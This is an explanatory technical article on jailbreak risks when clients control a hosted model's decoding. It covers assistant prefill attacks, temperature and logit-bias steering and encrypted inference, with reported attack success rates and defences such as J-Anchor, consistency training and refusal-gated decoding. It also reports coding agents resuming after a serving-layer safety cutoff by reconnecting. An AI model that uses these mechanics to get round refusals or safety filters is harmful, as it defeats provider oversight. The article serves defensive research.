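# Client control over a hosted language model's decoding: jailbreak risks and defences

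## How a hosted model generates text and where its safeguards sit

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most people who use a large model don't have a copy of it. They use a hosted model, which a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own servers. The provider keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, and answers requests over the internet. The software on the user's side, such as a web page or a developer's program, is called the client, and the user can alter it.

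Normally, the client sends a prompt and the provider's machines do everything needed to produce the reply. Some products and research designs instead let the client write the first words of the reply or choose every word of it, or they encrypt the conversation so that the provider cannot read it. The motives are mostly harmless, since developers want more control and users want shorter waits or more privacy. But providers also rely on their control over how replies are generated to prevent jailbreaks, in which someone gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to stop. How much these designs weaken that protection depends on where in the process the safeguards operate.

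### The generation loop

1. The client sends a prompt. The server adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's and splits the whole into tokens.
2. The model reads the sequence and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The result is the next-token distribution.
3. A decoding rule picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities.
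4. The server appends that token to the sequence and returns to step 2.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page for developers, lists further causes, among them a stop phrase that the developer has set and a refusal.

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes step 2 as p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) = softmax(f(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)), where f gives the logits. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, including those the loop has just added. Nothing in the sequence shows whether a token was sampled from this distribution at step 3 or came from somewhere else, so it matters a great deal who runs that step.

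The provider normally runs steps 2 to 5, a repeated process called decoding, while the client supplies the prompt and perhaps a few settings. The best known setting is temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, making unlikely tokens more likely, and values near 0 approach greedy decoding. *LatticeGen* (2023), a proposal for more private text generation, points out that the provider's server also sees both the prompt and the reply as raw text.

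### Safeguards on and around the loop

In *RISA*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort safety methods by when they act: during training, before generation, during generation or after it. Providers add a fifth type, which monitors the account rather than a single request.

The earliest safeguard is training, in which developers use examples and human preferences to adjust the model's weights until it declines harmful requests. During generation, most of the next-token probability after a harmful prompt then goes to tokens that open a refusal. These openings vary little. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) examined 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave to harmful test prompts under greedy decoding, and found that 87 began with the same four words. This fits earlier research they cite, which shows that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens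 of a reply.

A provider can also write safety into the decoding rule at step 3. Xu and colleagues noticed that refusal words still rank among the likelier tokens when a jailbreak works, though not at the top. They fine-tuned a second, more cautious copy of the model on its own refusals to 36 harmful questions, then ran both copies for the first few tokens of every reply. If p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the cautious copy's, the new score is p + α(q − p), rescaled so that the scores add up to one. Only tokens that rank high in both copies are considered. When α is 0, the scores depend only on the original model's probabilities. Raising α favours tokens that the cautious copy rates as more likely than the original does. Across five open models and six kinds of attack, the method reduced the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that end in a harmful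 reply, and added little computation.

Howard and colleagues' own rule works without changing the model's probabilities. The server first runs a short greedy trial. If the trial opens like a known refusal and continues as one, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the server discards the trial and samples as usual. At a temperature of 2, averaged over seven models, the rule kept 98.3% of the refusals that greedy decoding would have given, compared with 91.9% for ordinary sampling. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not help when the model would have answered a harmful prompt anyway.

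Guardrails are checks outside the model's own training that block unsafe prompts or replies. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three positions for them. Llama Guard, itself a language model, classifies the prompt before the main model runs. Other guardrails read the main model's internal state while it works. A check on the finished reply can catch harm that an innocent-looking prompt concealed, but the user has to wait for the whole text. *Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a hybrid that attaches a very small classifier to signals the model already computes at the first and last tokens of a reply, so the computation it adds does not grow with the length of the text. In OpenAI's products, an extra automated check can delay a reply, and the company may then withhold it, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity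 requests*.

Account monitoring happens outside the generation loop. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated monitoring of requests to the models that the company rates as most capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the developer supplies an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can suspend a single user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers with a zero-data-retention agreement face additional checks on individual requests, presumably because OpenAI has less history to review. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* announced a plan to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases.

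### A refusal that the model did not write

These layers can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) documents a clear case from tests of coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. OpenAI's serving layer, the software between the model and the client, screens traffic for cybersecurity risk. In 43 of the 801 runs with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, that layer flagged the content and cut off the model's output with a notice of its own. The coding tool on the client's side then reconnected and tried again. In 25 of the 43 runs, the output resumed and the run finished, and 23 of those runs solved their task. The other 18 ended at the interruption. The layer also screened inconsistently, stopping some attempts at a task and letting identical ones through.

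Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* documentation draws the same line, separating three cases: a classifier halts a reply midway, the input fails validation and produces an error code, or the model itself declines in ordinary prose. Refusals by the model itself seem to be far more common. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, 77% of harmful requests drew a message that did not comply and 2% ran into an error from a safety filter. The study included small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, though, so the 2% is a poor guide to any single commercial service.

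### Steering and inspection

A provider that hands over part of the loop can lose control over the choice of tokens. A client that gains this control can steer the model, that is, push it towards text it would not otherwise have chosen. The provider can also lose inspection, the ability to read prompts and replies or to have software check them.

The safeguards depend to different degrees on the provider controlling decoding and inspecting the text. A decoding rule applies during step 3, so whoever runs that step can leave it out. Prompt guardrails and account monitoring require inspection. A guardrail on the reply requires both, because a server can only withhold text that the client does not yet have, and a client that picks every token has the reply as it grows. Refusal training is part of the weights and requires no inspection, but it works through the token probabilities, so a client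 that ignores them can get around it.

A server can lose control and inspection separately or together. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes AR-HE, a system that runs the whole generation loop under homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. With LatticeGen, the server loses both control and inspection.

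| | Provider can read the conversation | Provider cannot read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider's server picks the tokens** | Ordinary hosting | AR-HE, by Kanpak and Unat: the server selects each token without learning which one it was |
| **Client picks some or all of the tokens** | Assistant prefill: the client writes the opening of the reply and the model continues from there | *LatticeGen*: the client picks the tokens and hides them among decoys |

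"Cannot read" slightly overstates the last cell, since LatticeGen offers a controlled degree of obfuscation, not full secrecy. The cell also covers designs that the table doesn't list. As Kanpak and Unat explain, the closest earlier systems for encrypted inference had no way to feed a selected token back into the encrypted computation. For every token, the server therefore has to send its encrypted logits to the client, which decrypts them, picks a token, encrypts it and sends it back. The client's control over token selection is an unintended result of this limitation.

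### A worked example

Suppose that after some harmful prompt a model puts 99% of its probability on an opening that refuses and 1% on an opening that begins to answer. (Treat each opening as a single token, to keep the sums easy.)

If the provider decodes greedily, the answering opening never appears. At temperature 1, it appears once in a hundred tries on average, so a user who sends the prompt a hundred times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once. At temperature 2, each probability becomes proportional to its square root, which raises the 1% to about 9%. A patient user may therefore get the answering opening by repetition alone, but the provider sees every request and can respond by capping the temperature, adding a guardrail or suspending the account.

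A party that chooses the token itself can select the 1% opening on the first attempt, and could do the same if the probability were one in a million. Training that makes the opening rarer therefore does not stop that party from using it.

The chance that a model refuses a harmful request varies from prompt to prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four open models, twenty times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed outcome at least once among refusal, partial answer and full answer. Requests for copyrighted text changed most. Howard and colleagues took prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding and drew ten samples for each at temperature 2. For 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts, at least one sample was a coherent reply that did not refuse. Some refusals are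 therefore almost certain, while others have close to an even chance of occurring. This difference is the main factor for a client who can only resample, but it matters much less to one who can choose the tokens.

A model that starts to comply may still refuse a sentence later, because step 2 runs again after every token. Howard and colleagues saw such replies, but they made up only 4.3% of the refusals that their detector missed. The model had begun these replies itself, so we can infer little from this figure about how often a model goes on to refuse after an opening that someone else has chosen.

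### Which party the protocols distrust

Cryptographers classify the parties to a protocol by what they might do. A semi-honest party (also called "honest-but-curious") follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol.

Research on private text generation usually treats the server as a semi-honest adversary. Kanpak and Unat make this assumption, as does *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), which runs the model Llama 3 8B on encrypted text and explicitly excludes servers that deviate from the protocol. The focus is on the server because these systems are designed to protect the user's text, which the server could otherwise read. The client already has its own prompt, so it poses no threat to the prompt's privacy.

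When work on encrypted inference does treat the client as a threat, the concern is usually that the client will learn the provider's weights. *Cachemir* (2026), another system for encrypted inference, assumes that both parties are semi-honest, because it aims to keep the provider's weights from the client as well as the client's input from the provider. A client that tries to get harmful text out of the model is a different threat. Min and colleagues observe that work on encrypted inference often leaves malicious clients out of scope, and they consider one that may submit any prompt and try to recover a reply the guardrail has suppressed, but otherwise follows the protocol. Their definition excludes a client that tampers with the token it returns at step 3, so a privacy proof can be sound and still have no bearing on jailbreaks.

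### What hosting is meant to preserve

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Whoever runs such a model is both client and provider, and so controls all five steps. This user can choose any token and set any temperature, and has no account that a provider could suspend. Decoding rules and guardrails exist only if the user installs them.

The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which is vulnerable to attack. Howard and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and others in which changing only the decoding settings disrupted the safety training of open models. Chang and colleagues mention another attack, which requires access to a model's internal activations. Researchers found that removing a single direction from these activations makes the model refuse harmful prompts less often. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and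 images, none of the open models showed a working safety filter, while the commercial ones had robust safety mechanisms. The benchmark counts both requests that the system blocks outright and refusals that the model writes. Hosting may not explain the whole gap, since commercial developers may also train their models differently.

Still, hosting lets the provider act after release, which training alone does not. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the provider can close an account, or add a classifier or change the decoding rule for every user. Nobody can impose such changes on weights that people have already downloaded. A design that lets the client steer decoding, or prevents the provider from inspecting it, removes some of this control even though the weights never leave the server.

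## Letting the client write the start of the model's reply

Assistant prefill hands over the smallest part of the generation loop. The client sends a prompt along with the first words of the answer, and the server continues from those words as if the model had produced them. From then on the server picks every token, and the provider can read the whole exchange. (Engineers also speak of a "prefill phase", in which a server processes the prompt before generating anything. That is a different thing.)

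Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write P for the next-token distribution, x for the prompt and ŷ₁ to ŷₖ for the k tokens that the client fixes. The model's first draw is then

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₖ)

The rest of the loop runs as before. In the studies below, k ranges from a few tokens to 500.

Chat interfaces come close to offering this feature by default. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) explains that a language model keeps no memory between requests, so the client resends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier replies. Unless the server checks those replies, it relies on the client to report them accurately. If the last message belongs to the assistant and the server continues it instead of starting a new one, the client has prefilled the reply.

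### What developers used it for

Anthropic's older developer guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended the feature for skipping introductory remarks, keeping a character consistent in role-play and forcing a format such as JSON, a standard way to lay out data for other programs. For instance, a program that extracts names from documents can start the reply with the first characters of a JSON record, and the model fills in the rest.

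Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a newer guide, adds that developers used prefill to resume interrupted replies, repeat reminders in long conversations and get past unnecessary refusals. Jailbreaks use the same mechanism. A developer whose harmless medical question was refused and someone seeking help with a weapon would both write a compliant opening and let the model continue, so only the content of the request distinguishes them.

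### Why a few words weaken refusal

The chance that a prompt x leads to a harmful reply is a sum over all the ways in which the reply could open:

P(harm | x) = Σₒ P(o | x) · P(harm | x, o)

The chance that a model responds harmfully to a prompt x is the sum, over all possible openings o, of P(o | x) × P(harm | x, o). P(o | x) is the chance that the model starts its reply with o, and P(harm | x, o) is the chance that harm follows once it has. Training can lower this sum by making compliant openings rare or by making the model stop complying after one. A client that prefills an opening sets that opening's probability to 1, so only the second kind of training still helps.

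In the earlier example, the answering opening had a probability of 1%. If 80% of replies with that opening are harmful, ordinary prompting produces a harmful reply in 0.8% of tries, while prefilling the opening produces one in 80%.

Refusal training has mostly made models unlikely to start a reply by complying. Struppek and colleagues trace prefill attacks to a 2023 study by Vega and others, which showed that simple prefills worked on early open models. In 2025, Qi and others argued that safety alignment should be "more than just a few tokens deep" and trained models to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. Researchers now call the weakness that prefills exploit "shallow alignment".

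*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested recovery training again. On Llama-3.1-8B, the training held the success rate of short prefills to 1% or less, but 500-token prefills succeeded 56% to 66% of the time, depending on the test set. On the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, long prefills succeeded 4% to 18% of the time. The training had moved refusal further into the reply, but on Llama it still often failed when the prefill was long enough.

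Yang and colleagues also tracked two signals inside the model during and after the prefill, a refusal signal (built from words such as "sorry" and "cannot") and a harmfulness signal (built from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous"). They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal state into the words it makes more likely later on. Both signals are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Of 572 short-prefill attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, 383 succeeded. In the successful attacks, the refusal signal fell from 1.57 to 0.72 during the prefill and averaged 0.23 once the model was generating freely. The harmfulness signal fell only from 1.55 to 1.30, and then averaged 1.15. The model's internal state still marked the request as harmful, but the tendency to refuse had nearly gone. Yang and colleagues call this refusal-state erosion.

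The contrast between the two signals depends on the position from which the change is measured. Measured from the last position before the reply, the harmfulness signal also drops steeply in successful attacks, from 3.80 to 1.30. Successful and failed attacks differ most clearly in the refusal signal during free generation, which averaged 1.58 when attacks failed. This is only a correlation, but the defence built on it, described below, suggests that the link is causal.

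### How large the effect is

Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open models on 179 harmful requests. An attacker who could try every prefill in the study got harmful answers to nearly 100% of the requests from almost all of the large recent models they highlight, and to 75% from the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. A request counts as answered if any of 115 attempts succeeds, which favours the attacker, so Struppek and colleagues also gave each model 115 attempts without prefill. DeepSeek-R1 still produced harmful answers to 83% of the requests, so prefill could add little. Most of the other large models refused far more often until the attacker prefilled the reply.

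For hosted models, Brůna and colleagues report jailbreak success rates of up to 99% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 76% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 when the client wrote the opening of the reply and, in some tests, part of the model's reasoning. Without that text, the same 100 prompts succeeded at most 1% of the time.

The gap between Claude and Gemini is hard to interpret because the experiment tested each model together with its hosting service. Brůna and colleagues point to prefill awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone has altered the conversation. Other researchers have found this ability to be inconsistent overall but emerging in recent Claude models, and Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefill among the things it evaluates. However, some of Claude's resistance may come from the service rather than the model, because customers cannot switch off Anthropic's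 safeguards, whereas Google leaves its safety filters for the Gemini 3 family off by default.

### Training the model to refuse from any position

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) try to change what the model does after a compliant opening. Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with and without a misleading addition to its input, in this case the prefill.

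For each harmful prompt, they run the original model up to the point where its reply would begin and record the next-token distribution, p, which normally favours a refusal. They then give the same prompt, with a prefill attached, to a copy of the model that they are training. At every position t along the prefill, they compare the copy's next-token distribution qₜ with p. The training minimises

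average over t of D(p, qₜ) + 0.1 · R

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and R is the ordinary training loss on a set of example refusals. The second term keeps the model from drifting into compliance everywhere, which would also make the distributions match. If D reached zero, the model would be as likely to start refusing in the middle of a prefilled sentence as at the beginning of the reply.

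Gautam and colleagues trained models on prefills in 23 styles for the prompts in ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, and tested them on 50 prompt-prefill pairs from a different set, AdvBench. After training, the difference between the compliance rates with and without a prefill fell from 52 percentage points to 0 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 36 to 0 on Gemma-3-27B. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 59.4% to 58.6%.

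Training against other problems gave only partial protection against prefilling. A version of Gemma trained against ordinary jailbreaks still showed 34% extra compliance on prefilled ClearHarm requests, compared with 52% for Gemma without that training.

Variants that match the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities failed because the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A prefill comes after the prompt, so the states over the prompt are the same with or without it, and comparing them provides no training signal. Two such variants left Llama's rate at 50% and 46%. One of them made Gemma worse, raising its rate from 36% to 80%.

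The zeros are encouraging, but they come from only 50 tests, so the true success rate could be as high as about 6%. Gautam and colleagues also did not vary the length of the prefill, and longer prefills defeated recovery training on the same Llama model. MMLU does not measure whether the trained model still continues a harmless prefill, such as the start of a JSON record. A provider that wanted to keep prefilling available to developers would have to check that first.

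### Restoring refusal while the model runs

J-Anchor, the defence Yang and colleagues based on their measurements, corrects the model's internal state during generation without changing its weights. It does this in four steps.

1. At the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, the server reads the refusal signal r₀ and the harmfulness signal h₀. The client's prefill comes later in the sequence, so it cannot affect this reading.
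2. A gate decides whether to act. The server takes the larger of the two signals at each of three layers of the model and averages them. If the average is 0.75 or less, the model runs untouched.
3. Otherwise the server sets a target for the refusal signal, ρ · max(r₀, h₀), where ρ is 2 or 3 depending on the model. Including h₀ gives a request that looks harmful a high target even if the refusal signal was weak to begin with.
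4. At every later token, the server compares the current refusal signal with the target and adds back the shortfall. It does so throughout the prefill. Once the model is generating freely, it steps in only when the signal has dropped below r₀.

(In the full method, each layer has several refusal directions, and the server corrects each one separately.)

The tests used 100 prompts from AdvBench, 313 from StrongREJECT and 159 from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, the largest set. Its last column shows how often the model refused the 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

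| Model | No prefill | Short prefill | Short prefill, J-Anchor | 500-token prefill | 500-token prefill, J-Anchor | Safe prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% | 4.0% → 5.6% |

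On the other two sets, no model exceeded 5% with J-Anchor running. J-Anchor had only a small effect on ordinary use. On a second set of 300 safe prompts, wrong refusals rose by between 0.7 and 5.3 percentage points, and accuracy on two sets of 100 maths problems dropped by at most three points. The effect was small in large part because of the gate. Without it, Qwen3.5-4B's score on the harder maths set fell from 87% to 43%.

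A rival method, Any-Depth Alignment, relies on shallow alignment instead of repairing it. Every 25 tokens, the server inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn and checks whether the model would refuse. The marker recreates the position where refusal training is strongest. In Yang and colleagues' tests with 500-token prefills, the version with a trained detector did at least as well as J-Anchor on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but worse on Gemma.

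J-Anchor's main advantage was supposed to be fewer wrong refusals, but whether it has that advantage depends on which model judges the replies. WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, classified Gemma's replies to 60.4% of the safe XSTest prompts as refusals under Any-Depth Alignment, against 16.0% under J-Anchor. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, the figures were 12.8% and 15.6%, and J-Anchor led to slightly more wrong refusals on all four models. The difference in maths looks more reliable, since Any-Depth Alignment lowered one model's score by 12 points.

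J-Anchor is weakest when its gate fails to open. Yang and colleagues ran 100 conversations with Qwen3.5-4B in which an attacking model approached a harmful request gradually and the last reply began with a 500-token prefill. The gate opened at some point in 84 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful reply. It never opened in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful reply. The attacker could adapt its messages to J-Anchor's behaviour, but nobody designed the prefills to defeat J-Anchor, so the rates in the table may overstate how well it works.

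J-Anchor suits a provider, which controls the server's code, but someone who has downloaded a model can leave J-Anchor out. Consistency training changes the weights, so downloaded copies keep the defence, although a user who can retrain an open model might undo it.

### Providers that withdrew the feature

Providers can also refuse to accept prefills. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, February 2026), and its release notes list the removal as a breaking change. A request that ends with a partial reply now returns an error on Claude 4.6 and later models, while older models still accept it. The restriction also applies to Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's migration guide.

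Anthropic explains the ban by saying that models have become better at following instructions, so "most use cases of prefill no longer require it". It doesn't mention jailbreaks, but safety may have played a part, since Anthropic tests its models for this weakness. However, Brůna and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 when it accepted prefills and found that it resisted nearly all of them, so Anthropic may not have needed the ban to protect its newer models.

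Anthropic has been more open about misuse in a related case. Its models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the client sends back with the next request. The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages that produced a block are unchanged. Anthropic says altering them is a common technique for illicit distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's output to train another model. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a mismatch causes an error by default for accounts created since August 31, 2026. The server can therefore verify some of the earlier conversation instead of relying on the client for all of it. The ban on prefill covers only the last message, and clients may still supply assistant messages elsewhere.

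The evidence on other providers comes from tests by Brůna and colleagues. OpenAI's main endpoints ignored a partial reply and started a new one. Google's own interface for Gemini 3 no longer accepted prefill, but a second interface, built for compatibility with OpenAI's software, still did, which shows that a restriction can miss one of several routes to the same model. DeepSeek's interface accepted both prefilled replies and client-written reasoning. Brůna and colleagues reported the weakness to the affected providers in May 2026, so some of this may have changed.

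### What developers lost

Developers complained about how Anthropic made the change. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax objected that there was no deprecation period, the notice software companies usually give before removing a feature. ProAndMax added that replacing prefills scattered across a codebase is "not a quick fix".

Some of the software that broke may never have used prefill on purpose. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a framework for building AI agents, describes silent failures and malformed requests when a conversation ended with a message from the assistant. Agno's fix adds a user message at the end. In June 2026, a customer of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, posted *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* on Google's developer forum. The customer included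 a log showing the prefill error and complained that over 70% of requests were failing.

These are mostly problems of moving to a new interface, and they should fade. The lasting loss is that developers can no longer guarantee the first words of a reply, as they could with a prefill, because the model may not follow an instruction to use them. Structured outputs are a good substitute for developers who need a fixed format, because the server enforces it. For role-play, or for getting past an unnecessary refusal, Anthropic offers only better prompting. For interrupted replies, it suggests quoting the unfinished text in the user's message. The model then reads that text as part of the prompt and writes the start of its own reply, where refusal training is strongest.

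However, a ban stops prefills of every length and style, including untested ones, and does not reduce the model's accuracy. The case for a ban is strongest for models that resist prefills poorly, as Gemini 3 Flash Preview did. But it does not fix the underlying weakness, shallow refusal, which can matter again whenever the early tokens of a reply come from outside the hosted model, as may happen when a small draft model on the user's device proposes them. A ban also does not protect open models.

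### What the provider can still check

Prefill lets the client partly steer the reply without limiting what the server can inspect. The server still reads the prompt and the prefill and generates everything after them, so a guardrail on the reply works as usual. Brůna and colleagues recommend that guardrails screen the prefill and any client-written reasoning as well as the prompt, but warn that this adds cost and that attackers can target the guardrails too.

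Safeguards that depend on the opening of a reply are less suited to prefilled replies. Howard and colleagues' decoding rule relies on a trial reply opening like a known refusal, which is unlikely after a compliant prefill. The classifier in Wu and colleagues' system draws partly on signals at the reply's first token, which the client may have chosen. A guardrail that reads the prompt, prefill and continuation together avoids both problems. The prefill may even make detection easier, since a harmful request that comes with its own compliant opening is easier to recognise than one disguised as innocent.

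## Client settings for sampling, token probabilities and output format

An assistant prefill puts the client's own words into the reply. Many interfaces have also offered settings that change how the server picks tokens without adding any text. The server still processes the conversation and runs the decoding loop, so the client can steer only through the few numbers and rules the interface accepts. Some of these settings have little effect, while others can make a token certain or impossible.

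### What each setting does to the odds

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, covers the common settings:

- Temperature runs from 0 to 2.
- Truncation discards unlikely tokens before sampling. With a setting called top_p at 0.9, the server samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. (Some providers also offer top_k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens.)
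- A token bias adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the client names.
- The server can return the probability of each token in the reply, along with those of up to 20 of the likeliest tokens at the same position.
- The client can require a format, usually by sending a JSON schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of value each may hold. For some tools it can send a formal grammar instead.

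Suppose that five single-token openings share all the probability after a harmful prompt. A, B and C begin refusals, while D and E begin answers. Sampling at temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T), then rescales the results to sum to one. Forbidding a token sets its probability to zero and rescales the rest.

| Opening | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, A forbidden |
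|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (refuses) | 64% | 85.3% | 44.4% | 0% |
| B (refuses) | 25% | 13.0% | 27.8% | 69.4% |
| C (refuses) | 9% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| D (answers) | 1% | 0.02% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| E (answers) | 1% | 0.02% | 5.6% | 2.8% |

When the client doubles the temperature, the chance that the response begins with an answer rises from 2% to 11%. Banning the most common refusal raises it only to 5.6%, because most of the freed probability goes to the other two refusals. Bans therefore steer the output only weakly unless they remove every refusal from the permitted tokens.

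Truncation limits the effect of a higher temperature. At temperature 1, a top_p of 0.9 keeps the three refusals (A, B and C) and removes both answering openings. At temperature 2, the refusals have only 88.9% of the probability, so the same top_p also keeps one answering opening if the server applies the temperature first.

A bias of b multiplies a token's odds by eᵇ, which is about 2.7 for a bias of 1 and about 10⁴³ for a bias of 100. This is why OpenAI describes the two ends of the range as a ban and an exclusive selection. But the same bias applies at every position in the reply, so a client that forces a token this way gets it repeatedly.

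### LMQL: the loop on the client's side

A client that ran the decoding loop itself could change the rule at every token. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) introduced LMQL, a language for this kind of control. A developer writes a short program that mixes prompt text with gaps for the model to fill, and adds rules about what may go in each gap. In one example, the model writes a packing list in which every item must come from a set such as passport, phone and keys.

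LMQL treats the model as a black box that returns logits. LMQL's own software works out which tokens the developer's rules allow, sets the probabilities of the others to zero (as in the last column of the table), applies the decoding rule specified in the program and appends the result. This decoding loop can therefore run on the client's machine while the server only computes the logits, a step known as the forward pass.

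The motives were convenience and cost. Checking a rule takes almost no computation compared with a call to the model, and a loop that skips forbidden continuations makes fewer calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report savings of 26% to 85% on paid interfaces. They also note that constraints can make a model write text it would otherwise never produce, which they count as a benefit because it can improve accuracy.

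The same property is a problem for safety, because the client can leave out a protective decoding rule and override the model's refusals. The provider can still inspect the output, since every call contains the whole text so far, and its server can decline to continue. (LatticeGen also sends the client a full distribution at every step, but without letting the provider inspect the text.) In most large commercial services, the client instead states the constraint and the provider's server enforces it.

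### Keeping refusals at high temperature

High temperature used to be of little use to anyone because it flattens the distribution, which makes thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely, and the text became incoherent. Newer truncation methods, such as min-p, keep the text coherent by adjusting the cut-off to the shape of the distribution. Developers want this for fiction and for drawing several different solutions to one problem, but it also keeps a reply coherent when high temperature has removed the refusal.

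Howard and colleagues found that sampling can make Qwen2.5-7B lose a refusal it would have given under greedy decoding. In all seven models they studied, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt can predict almost perfectly whether greedy decoding will refuse, so the refusal is largely settled before the first word. At a temperature of 2, however, 43% of samples on prompts that the model would refuse diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal. The rest still refused in different words, but an internal feature associated with refusal was active only about half as often.

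Their remedy, refusal-gated decoding, is the short greedy trial described earlier, which the server returns if it is a refusal and otherwise discards. To recognise refusals, the provider compiles a list of refusal openings for each model in advance. Some come from JailbreakBench, a public test set, a few are handwritten, and the rest come from the model's own refusals, which a separate classifier checks. After every token, the server compares the trial with the list and keeps it only if the text already starts with a listed opening or could still grow into one. For instance, it keeps "I" because "I cannot" is a common refusal. The user receives the trial only if the server keeps it until the reply ends or reaches its length limit.

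The server processes the prompt once and reuses that computation for both the trial and the sample, so the only extra work is the trial's tokens. Nothing from a failed trial remains in the sequence, so when the gate lets a prompt through, the reply has exactly the same distribution as it would without the gate.

A second version often skips the trial by using the classifier from the analysis above, which can make its prediction as soon as the server has processed the prompt. If the classifier confidently predicts a refusal, the server returns the greedy reply. If it confidently predicts an answer, the server samples a reply. The server runs the trial only when the classifier is unsure.

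Howard and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse, and drew ten samples for each at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Three classifiers voted on whether each reply was a refusal. Ordinary sampling did worst with the largest model on WildJailbreak, keeping 84.0% of the greedy refusals at a temperature of 2, compared with 96.1% with the gate.

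They also compared the gate with other ways of choosing which prompts to decode greedily. Shieldstral, like Llama Guard, is a separate model that classifies the prompt. TPC is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal state. The "full greedy reply" method generates the whole greedy answer before checking it.

| Method | Prompts the model would answer that keep normal sampling (JailbreakBench) | Added to the median response time |
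|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 86–94% | 4.5–18.7% |
| Shieldstral | 47–60% | 1.1–3.1% |
| TPC | 23–39% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Full greedy reply | 99–100% | 93–99% |
| Refusal gate | 99–100% | 2.2–4.3% |
| Refusal gate with classifier | 98–100% | 0–0.5% |

Shieldstral and TPC preserved about as many refusals as the gate did, but they also moved many other prompts to greedy decoding, including ones that the model answers even when decoding greedily. Switching those prompts adds little safety, since the model still answers them, and it removes the variety that high temperature was meant to provide. Llama Guard and Shieldstral also needed a second graphics processor.

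The gate also helps against someone who samples the same prompt repeatedly. At a temperature of 2 without the gate, models complied at least once in ten samples with up to 38.2% of the prompts they had refused. With the gate, that share fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model.

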